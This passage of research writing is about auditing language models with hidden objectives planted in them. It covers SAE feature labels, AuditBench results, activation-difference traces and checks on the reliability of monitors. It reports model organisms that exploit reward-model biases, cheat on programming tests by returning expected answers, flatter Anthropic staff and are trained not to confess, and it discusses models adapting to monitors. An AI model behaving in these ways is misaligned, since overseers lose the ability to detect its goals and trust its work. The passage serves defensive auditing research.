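The original SAE's training data included the documents used to plant the objective, an advantage most auditors would lack. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted a similar objective in Llama 3.3 70B and used an SAE made for the unmodified Llama. They ranked features by total activation at the token that introduces the assistant's answer and examined the top 20. One of them, feature 30277, activated where the model exploited a bias, such as when it gave a country's population in brackets for no reason or added a film recommendation.

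In the original Llama, feature 30277 is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. A label based on that text would probably be something like "technical content", so an auditor searching the labels for "deception" or "hidden goal" would miss the feature. It was useful here because researchers looked at what it did in the new model.

It is less clear that training gave the feature a new meaning, because the researchers describe its activation in the original model on ordinary conversations, not on the same biased answers. The feature may always have responded to odd factual asides. The researchers also didn't run an auditing game with the new model, and say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team discover the objective.

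### How much labels helped across many models

*AuditBench* provides a broader test, with 14 hidden behaviors each planted in four ways, producing 56 models. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat alone. SAE features gave little benefit overall. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58%.

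The one exception involved models that were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. For one such model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, because labels about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. But an activation oracle did better (14 of 16), as did two tools that used only prompts (15 of 16 each).

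In another case, the agent had a relevant label but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE produced the label "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator might have connected this label to the cheating, so the low score for SAEs is partly due to the agent.

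The agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right, so wrong guesses did not lower its score. Every model in the benchmark also had a planted flaw. The results therefore give some idea of how often labels help to find a real flaw, but not of how often they would suggest a flaw in a model without one, which the probability calculation also requires.

Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) ran 33 model organisms and their original versions on 10,000 random texts, then averaged the difference between each pair's activations on the first five tokens. The texts were unrelated to the planted behavior, yet adding the average difference to a model's activations often made it write about the subject of its fine-tuning. For example, a model trained to express a love of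 cats offered "a cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

The trace probably appeared because all the training examples shared one subject, which the model learned to represent all the time. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the trace, but sometimes also weakened the planted behavior. A flaw that emerged gradually from many kinds of training task probably wouldn't leave such an obvious trace.

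Audit success also depends on how researchers plant the flaw. In *AuditBench*, models that learned a behavior from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51% for the easiest kind of model to 22% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had also received the stronger training against confessing. Documents may give the model a concept that is already close to a description in words, which a label could match more easily. The reward-model objective came from documents too, so three successes out of four may overstate how well auditors would do with a natural flaw.

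### Checks that make a label worth more

Labels can still be useful, but a single label is weak evidence on its own. Several checks can strengthen it, and each guards against a different failure.

Before testing a label, auditors should write down which feature they will use, at what threshold, and what would count as a success. This prevents them from searching a long list afterwards for a label that fits what the model did. Feature 30277 came from such a search. A proper test would apply it unchanged to another model with the same hidden objective and to a model without that objective.

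The next step is to test the label on new data, which can show that it was wrong from the start or only tracks a topic. The data should include innocent transcripts on the same subject, preferably from the model's own work. For 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 5%, auditors need 59 independent innocent transcripts with no false alarms, or 93 with one. That number is manageable, and innocent transcripts are much easier to collect than confirmed cases of scheming.

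Steering in both directions, at several strengths, shows whether a feature affects behavior as its label suggests. It can reveal that the feature has no effect, or that, like "unsafe and risky code", it can both prompt an action and prevent it. Researchers should also try the same steering on a model without the suspected fault. In *AuditBench*, steering towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, because the steered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. A confession under steering is therefore weak evidence unless models without the fault rarely produce the same one.

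Auditors can detect an outdated label by refitting the monitor and running the old and refitted versions on the same confirmed cases, leaving out any used for the refit. If only the refitted monitor detects them, the way the model encodes the concept has probably changed. If both miss them, the model may encode the concept in a way that this kind of monitor can't read, and another refit is unlikely to help.

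Two features from one SAE can both miss whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, while a probe on the full activations might still detect it. This is one reason to use several kinds of monitor. At least one method should not use activations. One behavior in *AuditBench* was giving only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the tools that read or changed activations helped find it. But when the agent had the model write the *user's* messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

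Developers should keep one monitor out of both training and selection, to catch a model that has adapted to the others. It should differ from the monitors they use, since a second probe trained on the same data and layer may fail along with the first. If developers retrain because this monitor flags the finished model, it has become part of selection, and they need a new monitor to check the result.
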